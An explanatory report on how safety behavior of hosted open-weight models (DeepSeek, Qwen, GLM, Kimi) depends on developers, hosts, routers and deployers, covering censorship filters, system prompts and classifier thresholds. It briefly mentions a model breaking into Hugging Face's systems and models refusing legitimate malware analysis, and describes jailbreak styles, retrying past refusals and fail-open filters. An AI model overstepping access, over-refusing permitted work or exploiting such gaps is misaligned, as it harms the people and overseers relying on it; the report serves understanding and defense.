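# Who is responsible for the safety behavior of an open-weight model hosted by another company

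## What is a hosted open-weight model, and what decides how it behaves?

A large language model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, learned during training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published this file, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. Well-known examples include DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, all from Chinese companies, and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

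Few users own machines large enough to run the bigger models, so most rent access from a host, a company that keeps a copy of the weights on its own servers and sells answers over the internet. The host may not have trained the model and, depending on the license, may never have dealt with the company that did. It can serve the weights as released, add filters around them or train them further. Nearly everyone involved can change some part of what the model refuses, says and reports, and responsibility for each part depends largely on who can change it.

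This way of using models has grown fast. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, ranks models by how many tokens it processes for each. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla count in which seven of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ended November 22, up from about 7 trillion in the comparable week of 2025. One DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of the 2026 total. These figures are not market shares, because they exclude traffic sent directly to a developer or a cloud provider. Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue.

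A popular model can have more than 20 hosts. In the last quarter of 2025, 24 of the 29 hosts listed on AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests among them, offered at least one DeepSeek model, and 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1 (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*). Outside China, at least 16 hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, were selling DeepSeek's latest model in November 2026 (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

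### The companies in the chain

The developer trains the weights in stages. A long main run on huge amounts of text gives the model its knowledge and its ability to continue a passage. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and shapes its tone and which requests it refuses. A modifier further trains or edits the released weights before anyone serves them. For instance, the coding tool Cursor made its Composer model by fine-tuning (further training) a large Chinese open-weight model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

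Hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run the weights. A router such as OpenRouter picks a host for each request. The deployer builds a product with the model and offers it to users. (OpenRouter calls hosts "providers". The EU's AI Act gives both "provider" and "deployer" different, legal meanings.) Companies often have several of these roles at once. DeepSeek hosts its own models, Cursor was both modifier and deployer, and OpenRouter also runs a chat page, which makes it the deployer for people who use that page.

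| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing of the traffic on other companies' servers, unless a host shares it | The weights before release, the license, later versions |
| Modifier | The released weights and its own training data | The weights |
| Host | Full prompts and answers, and its own settings | Everything from the input filter to the output filter, including the weights |
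| Router | Prompts and answers in transit, and which host served them | The choice of host, filters, the length of the prompt |
| Deployer | Its users' messages and the answers | The system prompt, its own filters, the choice of model, router and sometimes host |
| User | The final answer | Only the user's own messages |

OpenRouter stores the size and timing of each request but by default does not keep prompts, except for material flagged as possible child sexual abuse and traffic to certain endpoints that retain data to prevent abuse. Each host that it routes requests to has its own policy on how long it keeps prompts and whether it trains on them.

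A deployer can also limit what the host learns. DuckDuckGo, which runs the chat service Duck.ai, removes users' IP addresses and other identifying data before passing on their prompts, as its *Do any of these providers see my prompts?* explains. The host still needs the text of the prompts, but for two open-weight models, its staff cannot read that either. DuckDuckGo uses a host called Tinfoil, which runs gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B inside a Trusted Execution Environment, a sealed part of the hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. This protects users' privacy but makes oversight harder, because Tinfoil's staff cannot review suspicious conversations. Any filtering has to happen inside the sealed environment or on DuckDuckGo's side.

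### One request, from the app to the host and back

Suppose a company builds a homework helper on a DeepSeek model and accesses the model through OpenRouter. A pupil asks the helper about a chemical reaction.

The app first adds a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message with instructions for the model. Here it might tell the model to stick to schoolwork and to decline anything about explosives. The model follows these instructions only to the extent that post-training has taught it to.

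The request then reaches the router, where the homework company may have set up filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and can block them. OpenRouter lets customers write text-matching rules that either replace the matching words with a placeholder or reject the request with an error before it reaches any model. Another optional check, described in OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection*, looks for common attempts to override a model's instructions. The router may also shorten the prompt. According to OpenRouter's *Message Transforms*, if an endpoint (one host's address for one model) accepts 8,192 tokens or fewer, OpenRouter by default cuts text from the middle of prompts that are too long for it. This could remove a safety instruction in the middle of a long conversation, though one at the very start would normally remain.

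OpenRouter then chooses a host. By default it compares price, speed, waiting time, capacity, failure rate and "quality", which *Provider Routing* defines as whether the model's calls to outside tools are well formed. It picks a host for each request by a weighted random draw that sends most traffic to hosts close to the best. None of these criteria measures what a host's version of the model refuses, so two pupils who ask the same question in the same minute can get answers from different hosts with different filters. Follow-up messages in a conversation usually go to the same host, because it has stored its processing of the earlier messages, but if a request fails, the router tries another host. A customer who wants to know where requests go can restrict them to named hosts and turn off these fallbacks.

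The host can change the most about how a hosted model behaves. It may run an input filter, often a small model trained to recognize dangerous requests, and it may add its own system prompt. The host's software then applies the chat template, a fixed format that combines the list of messages into a single text, with markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Some templates also insert a default system prompt when the request has none. The model learned its refusals in post-training on text in one particular format, so they may be less reliable if the host gets that format wrong.

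The model then computes its output using its weights, which may be the reference weights, exactly as the developer released them, or a modifier's version. Either way, the host may have quantized them, which means storing each number at lower precision to save memory and computing time. Most models use 16 bits per weight. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at that precision and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, but the rounding changes nearly every weight slightly. OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts, depending on the method. Customers can filter hosts by precision, with "unknown" as one of the options.

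What the weights produce at each step is a score for every possible next token. The host's software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a sampling setting called the temperature. A higher temperature evens out the odds. Take a model that at $T = 1$ opens its reply to some dangerous question with a refusal 95% of the time, and suppose for simplicity that only one other opening is possible. At $T = 2$ the refusal's share drops to about 81%, and at $T = 0.5$ it rises above 99%. The weights are identical in all these cases. The deployer can request a temperature, but by default OpenRouter may send the request to a host that does not support every setting in it. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* recommends a stricter option to avoid such "silent parameter drops".

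Finally, the host may check the answer with an output filter, which can withhold it or cut it off partway. The text then goes back through the router to the app, where the homework company can run one more check before the pupil sees it. The model can keep the same name throughout this process.

### The "service object"

Li and colleagues draw the natural conclusion that a model's name is too coarse a label for what a customer buys. They define a hosted open-weight model as a "service object":

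$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

Here $v$ is the label of the model variant, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, and $p$ is the host. The protocol $\pi$ covers the request formats that the endpoint accepts and how it handles them. $W$ is the amount of text the endpoint actually accepts, which can be less than the model was built for, and $C$ is the price list. $L$ is the spread of waiting times and speeds, and $R$ is how reliable the endpoint is and how well a customer's software can recover from its errors. The time of measurement, $t$, is included because a host can change any of the others from one week to the next.

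The entry $v$ needs care because it is only a label. Li and colleagues note that a host may quantize or fine-tune a model, watermark its output, add safety layers, transform prompts, change the default sampling settings or quietly send requests to a related variant, all under the advertised name. They therefore separate claims about a checkpoint (one exact set of saved weights) from claims about a named variant or a model family, and they do not claim that any two hosts run the same checkpoint.

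The study measured properties such as price, speed and compatibility, so its definition leaves out safety behavior. To be useful here, the definition would also have to cover the system prompts, filters and refusals found at a particular endpoint at a particular time. Several of the study's authors work for AI Ping, which has a commercial interest in showing that hosts differ. That is a reason for some caution about the routing results, but the definition does not depend on them. The definition implies that a safety test of "DeepSeek-V3.1" tests one variant at one host on one date, and a result from DeepSeek's own service may not apply to the homework helper.

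### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Some safeguards are part of the weights. If post-training has taught a model to decline requests for nerve agent recipes, every exact copy will tend to decline them, whoever runs it, until someone trains that tendency away or works around it. Other safeguards, such as filters, system prompts, abuse monitoring, and the power to close an account, are part of the system a particular company runs, so they don't come with the downloaded weights. The same is true of the permissions a deployer sets when a product lets a model run code or open files. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face (a platform for sharing models), told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model".

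"Safety behavior" covers at least three different things, and the distinction matters for who can change them.

Refusing harmful requests is the most familiar safety behavior. A refusal can come from post-training, a system prompt or a filter, and the user often cannot tell which. Models can also refuse legitimate requests. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

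Avoiding or slanting political answers is a separate behavior. Chinese developers train some models to deflect questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, or to give the government's account. If this behavior is in the weights, an American host that serves the reference weights will reproduce it, though the host probably doesn't want to. A modifier can try to train it out, and a host can add or counteract a slant with a system prompt. People disagree about whether this behavior counts as a safeguard, but technically it works much like a refusal.

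A platform can block or report content regardless of how the model behaves. OpenRouter screens requests in transit to any model for child sexual abuse material, and may keep flagged content for human review and report it to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, retains traffic for some models on Bedrock for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Retraining the weights doesn't affect these safeguards, but moving to another host or router can remove them.

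### How a closed model differs

Developers also offer closed models through other companies' clouds, and they do not always run the models themselves. Anthropic operates its Claude models on Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, while Microsoft operates OpenAI's models there, InfoQ (2026) reports. On Bedrock, AWS runs models in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. However, AWS's *Data retention* lists a mode that lets AWS share customers' prompts and answers with the developer, and certain models are available only to customers who accept it.

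In all these arrangements, the developer of a closed model keeps control over who holds the weights. A cloud provider holds them under a contract, which can specify who filters what, and the developer can tighten its safeguards when a new risk appears. An open-weight developer has much less control, though a license gives it some leverage. Moonshot AI, for example, requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms, as Bresnick notes. But if DeepSeek releases a safer version of a model, the copies already on other companies' servers stay as they are until each host decides to replace them.

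## Which of the developer's safeguards stay behind when another company hosts the model?

The best-documented case of safeguards staying behind is DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which normally writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, both in its own chat app and as open weights. The app quickly became popular in the West, and Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, warned readers that it had "Chinese censorship built in". DeepSeek had built the censorship into both the weights and the filters around them, and other hosts received only the weights.

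Political questions are a good test of which restrictions stay with a model when another company hosts it. Western hosts have little reason to block questions about Tiananmen Square, so if a model refuses one on an American or European server, the refusal probably comes from the weights.

### The filter that deletes answers

DeepSeek's chat service sometimes starts to answer a question, then removes the answer from the screen and replaces it with an error message. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, worked out how this happens. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. They asked each question in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times per service, and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and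 the companies' servers. This let them compare what a server sent with what the user saw. (DeepSeek's site was running V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, rather than R1.)

The server sends an answer in small chunks as the model produces it, while a filter checks the growing text. If the filter finds something objectionable, the server stops and sends a "content filter" code in place of the normal end-of-answer code. The browser then removes the text it has already shown. By that point, DeepSeek's server had typically sent almost the whole answer. When asked who leads China, for instance, the model named Xi Jinping, and the filter then blocked the answer in at least four of five attempts in each language.

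DeepSeek also blocked some questions before the model began to answer, including "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese. Counting all stages, it blocked 88 of the 240 question versions at least once, and about 62% of its blocks came at the output stage. Blocks on the question were very consistent, but output blocks were much less so. Across the five services, only 29 of the 349 affected questions triggered an output block every time, presumably because a model words its answer differently on each attempt.

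Ablove and colleagues note that the open versions of the models lack these filters. DeepSeek has a legal reason to run the filters, since Chinese rules require generative AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and post-training alone is too unreliable to guarantee that. A host in Virginia has no such duty. However, Chinese law also affects training. According to Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, the law obliges Chinese platforms to build the Communist Party's censorship into the models themselves.

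Developers of other apps usually connect to DeepSeek through its software interface (API), where outright blocks seem to be rare. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this API to ask R1 to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Under 2% of the requests failed, four with the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight with a blank response. For another 72 topics, R1 discussed the subject in its reasoning, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

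The error messages come from outside the model. The 72 omissions could come from the weights or from some undisclosed step between the model's reasoning and its answer. Some may not be censorship, because a keyword count also flags an answer that discusses the topic in other words. A customer who moves from DeepSeek's API to another host will stop getting the error messages but may notice little other difference.

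### One small test in three settings

Interconnected's *Was Zuck Right About Chinese AI Models* describes a very small direct comparison of hosts. The blog's author asked DeepSeek and Qwen models whether any politically significant event happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi Jinping is a good president. The models ran on a laptop, on their makers' own chat services and on Nebius, a cloud company with data centers in Finland and France.

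| Setting | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Answered both | Answered both |
| Maker's own service | Declined both | Answered on 1989, gave an error message on Xi |
| Nebius | Refused on 1989, answered on Xi in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency | Answered both |

Interconnected concludes that the censorship happens in the cloud layer. Qwen's results fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek's results on Nebius don't. A European host would be unlikely to add a filter for questions about 1989, so DeepSeek's refusal there most likely came from the weights. The laptop ran DeepSeek-V2, an older model, and the other two settings may have run a later one, which could explain the difference without any filter. The test covered two questions and took less than an hour, so it can't settle much, as the post acknowledges.

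### What R1's weights censor

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the censorship that remains when someone runs R1 privately, without DeepSeek's service. They distinguish two kinds. Global censorship is refusal that R1 shares with a set of reference models, such as OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Requests for bomb instructions are an example. Local censorship is when R1 refuses or gives a distorted answer and the reference models do not. ("Local" here refers to one developer's policies, and has nothing to do with running a model on a local computer.)

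Refusals on an existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party reveal little about Chinese censorship, because most of the prompts ask for something harmful that happens to involve China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the full set.

Naseh and colleagues therefore built a new set of prompts. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had vanished from the Chinese internet but that the news organization China Digital Times had archived. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these topics, and the researchers searched two large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts for questions that people had asked. They discarded every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or a small Llama model flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept only those it censored. This left about 10,030 prompts in English, roughly nine-tenths of them from Twitter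 and Reddit.

R1 gave its censored answers without any reasoning. Of these, 97.3% were stock answers favorable to China, and the other 2.7% were open refusals. Asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 declared that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times and looked forward to "complete reunification". A host that tested R1 by counting refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship, and a user who didn't already know the subject might take a stock answer for a normal one.

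The researchers kept only prompts that R1 censors, so its 100% censorship rate on the set doesn't measure how often it censors in ordinary use. They also made a second set of 2,880 questions, 30 for each category, without selecting for R1's response. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward. This is strong evidence that the full model censors heavily on sensitive Chinese topics, but those topics are a tiny part of what most people ask about.

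The larger set is still useful for comparing R1 with related models and across languages.

| Model | Language | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100%, by selection |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud | English | 13.4% |
| Six small models distilled from R1 | English | 0.15–0.30% |

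V3's 13.4% consists of 12.92% Type 1 answers and 0.48% refusals, most of which concerned Tiananmen Square. Some of DeepSeek's political censorship therefore appeared on an American company's cloud, though how much is uncertain. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that in a test by the search company Perplexity, which was promoting its own retrained R1, V3 censored roughly 73% of sensitive queries and the original R1 about 85%. Naseh and colleagues' choice of prompts probably doesn't explain their lower figure for V3, since V3 should, if anything, be more likely than average to censor prompts that R1 censors. Perplexity's judges also rated answers for evasiveness, which may be a broader standard, and its questions may have been more pointed.

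The distilled models are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 samples. They have "DeepSeek-R1" in their names, but they censor almost nothing. They are also the easiest versions to run at home, because the full R1 has 671 billion parameters and would take up more than 300 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. A test of "R1" on a laptop is therefore probably a test of a distilled model, and is weak evidence of how the full model will behave when another company hosts it.

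Distillation can transfer censorship, though. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a 1,000-sample reasoning dataset to which they added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. The censorship also spread to other China-related topics. DeepSeek's own distillation data therefore probably contained very few censored answers, but a modifier who trains a model on R1's output could transfer the censorship unintentionally.

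### Newer models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has found similar patterns in later releases. In September 2025 CAISI reported that R1, its updated version R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1 echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives V3.1's rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models, and attributes the pattern to the weights rather than to a service's filters. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with an enlarged set of questions, and the model's answers endorsed about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. These scores measure how many talking points an answer endorses, so they aren't comparable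 with the shares in *R1dacted*. They do suggest that checking a hosted model only in English will understate the problem.

The most useful recent evidence on refusals of harmful requests is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without added filters. It did not query Z.ai's own service or any third-party host, and it warned that results there might differ, especially on safeguards.

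Run as a bare copy, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, so some of its safeguards remain when another company hosts it. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a software flaw, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, which CAISI tested with their developers' filters switched on. The comparison is a fair guide to what a customer gets from a closed service and from a bare copy of GLM-5.2, but it can't show whose post-training is better.

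Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar approach. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that did not use the developers' own services. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Neither institute measured how much protection Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service adds, so it is unknown how much is lost when another company hosts either model.

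A direct comparison might now be possible for Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI produced *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, after Moonshot had launched the model but before it published the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Moonshot has since released the weights, so someone could repeat the test on a downloaded copy. The model may have had few safeguards against hacking to lose, even when Moonshot hosted it.

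### Bans, monitoring and recall

A developer loses the ability to monitor for abuse, ban accounts, improve a filter after someone finds a way around it, or withdraw the model. AISI describes this loss as permanent once the weights are public.

Someone DeepSeek bans for trying to write malware can open an account with another host of the same model, and that host has no way of knowing about the ban unless DeepSeek tells it. If DeepSeek later finds that the model's advice on some subject is good enough to be dangerous, it can take the model off its own service the same day, but it can only ask other hosts to do the same.

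Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen safeguards. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" program, they reported. The delay could help every later user, because any refusals that Z.ai trained into the weights during that time would reach all hosts. Identity checks work only where Z.ai controls the login. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

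The developer's loss of control is also part of what makes open weights attractive. AISI lists among the benefits that no provider can change or retire a model a customer depends on, and that customers can run the model without sending data to the developer. Users outside China who want a direct answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown are also better off without DeepSeek's output filter.

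## How do hosts and routers add safeguards of their own?

A host can add safeguards to an open-weight model without training it further, mainly through system prompts and filters. A system prompt works only if the model follows it, while a filter can work even when the model ignores its instructions, as long as the filter detects the problem.

### Who writes the system prompt, and whose instructions win

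A single request can include system prompt text from the developer, who can put a default in the chat template, the host, who can add text on its own servers, and the deployer, who usually sends a system prompt with each request. Anyone who opens an account with the host can call the model directly and write a different system prompt or none. The homework company's instruction to decline questions about explosives therefore applies only to its homework helper, not to other products on the same endpoint.

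Template defaults are especially easy to lose. For example, the template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models inserts a statement that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, but only if the request has no system prompt. This default has little to do with safety, but a safety instruction in the same place would also disappear when a deployer sent a system prompt, probably without the deployer noticing. Any host can also edit the template, because it is a text file that comes with the weights.

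When instructions conflict, a model gives some priority over others only because post-training taught it to, and no separate program enforces the ranking. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above "developer" messages, which normally hold the deployer's instructions, and both above the user's. Many other open-weight models have only one place for a system prompt, so the host's and deployer's text share it with equal status. If a host's prompt forbids discussion of weapons and a military history site's prompt invites it, the outcome depends on wording, order and training, and may change from one question to the next.

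Users can sometimes persuade a model to stop ranking system instructions above their own. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which appeals to social authority often overrode the distinction between system and user instructions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of safeguards by the research organization FAR.AI, recommends training models so that a user's message can't disable safety behavior or redefine the model's role. A host can't count on every developer having done this well, so it is better off using a filter for any rule that must hold even against its own customers.

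Anyone can read a template default, because the developer publishes it with the weights. A host's own addition is harder to see, because the host inserts it into the text after the request arrives at its servers, and it doesn't have to appear in the reply. A deployer can write instructions to counter the addition but can't delete it.

### How much a safety prompt helps

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of safety prompts on small open-weight models. They wrapped each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, in six well-known jailbreaks, which made 3,120 prompts per model. Jailbreaks are texts designed to get around a model's refusals, such as an instruction to play an amoral AI or to begin the reply by agreeing. The researchers then tried two system prompts. One described the model's role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") and included an instruction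 to refuse harmful requests politely but firmly. The other described its task, which was to give helpful, accurate and safe answers and refuse anything that could cause harm. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe.

| Model | Safe answers with no safety prompt | With the role prompt | With the task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.4% |
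| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 96.5% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 92.7% |

These are large gains for two sentences of text. Qwen3-8B's unsafe answers fell from 24.4% to 1.2% with the role prompt, and on a second set of harmful requests, HarmBench, its safe answers rose from 64.3% to 96.8%. (The average gains that Wang and colleagues state in their text, 15.2 and 12.8 percentage points, don't match their own table, so the figures for individual models are a better guide.)

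The protection can be fragile, though. Deployers often add a few sample exchanges to a prompt to show the model what they want. When the researchers added three harmless ones, such as a question about the capital of France, to the task prompt, Qwen-7B-Chat's share of safe answers dropped from 96.5% to 75.3%. They suggest that examples compete with the task prompt's instruction for the model's attention but reinforce a role prompt. The claim about role prompts looks doubtful, because across all four test sets examples lowered the role prompt's average safety slightly, by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the results varied by several points in both directions. A deployer would have to test the complete prompt, because testing the safety sentences alone doesn't predict its effect well.

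It is also unclear how far the results apply to the models that most hosts sell. The tested models had at most 8 billion parameters, and some date from 2023. The jailbreaks were fixed texts, not adapted to the safety prompt. The comparison leaves out the two models that did worst under attack, DeepSeek-7B-Chat (21.7% safe) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (35.4%), so it doesn't show whether a safety prompt can make up for weak refusals. It also doesn't measure how many legitimate requests a safety prompt causes a model to refuse.

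### How a filter handles a request

Most filters are classifiers, models that sort text into categories instead of writing it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the ones on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They rate each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Number these levels from 0 to 3, and let $s_c$ be the severity in category $c$ and $\tau_c$ the threshold that the customer or Microsoft has set. The filter acts if

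$$s_c \geq \tau_c \quad \text{for at least one category } c.$$

Azure's default threshold is medium, so text that scores medium or high in any category triggers the filter. Other classifiers return a yes-or-no result for whether a prompt is a jailbreak or an answer copies protected text.

A low threshold makes a strict filter, which is easy to get backwards. Microsoft appears to have done so in its overview of guardrails (bundles of filter settings), where a table labels the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive". According to the descriptions in the same table, low flags everything from low severity up, while high flags only the most severe content. A deployer who trusted the labels and chose "high" for a children's product would get the weakest filter short of turning it off.

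If a request crosses a threshold at the input stage, Azure returns an error instead of an answer. When its output classifier withholds an answer, Azure attaches a "content_filter" code. This lets the app's software, but not the user, distinguish the host's filter from a refusal by the model. According to AWS, Amazon's Bedrock runs its input checks in parallel and, if one triggers, discards the model's work and returns a message the customer wrote in advance.

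Some filters can report or mask content instead of blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, which reports what the filter finds but takes no action, and a masking option, which replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME}. Azure and Google have similar report-only settings. These settings are useful for testing a filter on real traffic, but they protect people only if someone acts on the reports.

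Azure's filter can also fail without the user noticing. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and returns the same status code as a normal success. An error message further down in the response shows that the filter did not run, and Microsoft advises deployers to check for it. Rejecting every request whenever the filter breaks would take many products offline, but letting requests through means that deployers can rely on the host's filter only if their own software checks for that message.

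### Streamed answers and visible reasoning

Many apps show an answer while the model is still writing it. By default, Azure and Bedrock hold back each chunk until the filter has checked it, which adds delay. Both also offer an asynchronous mode that sends text immediately, so users may see harmful text before the filter flags it.

For GPT models on Azure, Microsoft promises in *Content streaming* that a warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. A user could read or copy something harmful in that space, which is about 170 words of English. Microsoft recommends that the app remove the text from the screen after the warning, much as DeepSeek's chat service does with political answers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same trade-off and says that the asynchronous mode can't mask personal information.

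Bedrock's guardrails check prompts and answers but not reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Open-weight reasoning models normally produce their reasoning as plain text, and the deployer decides whether users see it. If a deployer on Bedrock displays it, users see text that the guardrails haven't checked. That text may be more harmful than the answer, as Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* warns about that model.

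A host can also filter the model's reasoning. Timm and colleagues point out that the reasoning may reveal a harmful plan even when the final answer is in code or another language, so this filter could catch what an output filter misses. They also recommend classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, which users may find harder to fool than a text filter. A host can build these classifiers for any open-weight model because it runs the weights itself, but deployers and routers can't because they receive only text.

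### Correct blocks and wrong ones

Suppose a host handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would block 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the requests it blocks would be harmful.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags, the share of blocks that are correct is

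$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Because harmful requests are rare, even a small $f$ can make most blocks wrong. For half its blocks to be correct, this filter could flag at most 0.09% of harmless requests, about one in 1,100. If the host ran the same filter only on accounts that already looked suspicious, and 5% of their requests were harmful, 83% of the blocks would be correct. This is one reason for a host to watch accounts over time as well as check single messages.

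Adding a second filter with the same error rates can help or hurt, depending on how the host combines the two. If their errors are independent and either filter can block a request, they catch 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests but wrongly block about 19,900 harmless ones. If both must agree to block, they catch only 810 and wrongly block about 100. Real filters tend to make the same mistakes (a crime novelist's request will probably trigger both), so the actual differences would be smaller.

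Vendors usually advertise only one of these rates. AWS says its guardrails block up to 88% of harmful content, but a deployer can't judge the filter without also knowing $f$ for its own users. Some users are much more likely than others to trigger wrong blocks. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* cites police analysts who review threats and health workers who process crisis notes. Varshney (2025), a Microsoft moderator, told a customer on the company's support forum that Azure's default filter sometimes blocks legitimate text containing personal information, and suggested a custom filter with different thresholds.

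There is a little direct evidence on how much a host's filter adds to an open-weight model's safety. PointGuard AI's *PointGuard Labs Report* tested DeepSeek R1 on Azure with and without Microsoft's filters. Jailbreaks succeeded about 37% of the time without the filters and 5% with them. The model still failed very often in other areas that PointGuard considers critical. PointGuard sells security testing and benefits from alarming results, but the drop in jailbreaks reflects well on Microsoft and would be expected from a filter that Microsoft built partly to recognize them.

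### What is on by default, and who can turn it off

Azure, Bedrock, Google and OpenRouter differ most in what happens if the customer does nothing.

| Host or router | On by default | What the customer can add or change | Who can turn the main filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Filters on prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, plus checks for jailbreaks and copied text | The threshold for each category | Only customers that Microsoft has approved |
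| Bedrock | Abuse detection, including for child sexual abuse images | Guardrails with filters, banned topics and banned words | The customer, unless its own administrators enforce a guardrail |
| Google's managed Llama 4 (2025) | No Llama Guard filter | Llama Guard or Google's Model Armor, through separate calls | The customer, who has to set it up in the first place |
| OpenRouter | Screening for child sexual abuse material | Text-matching rules and a check for prompt injection | The customer, for the optional checks |

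Azure has the strongest defaults. When Microsoft began hosting DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, it described its filtering as on by default "with opt-out options". For the models Microsoft sells directly, which now include R1-0528, customers need its approval to opt out, though any customer can adjust the thresholds. Microsoft notes that filtering isn't available for some types of model in its catalog.

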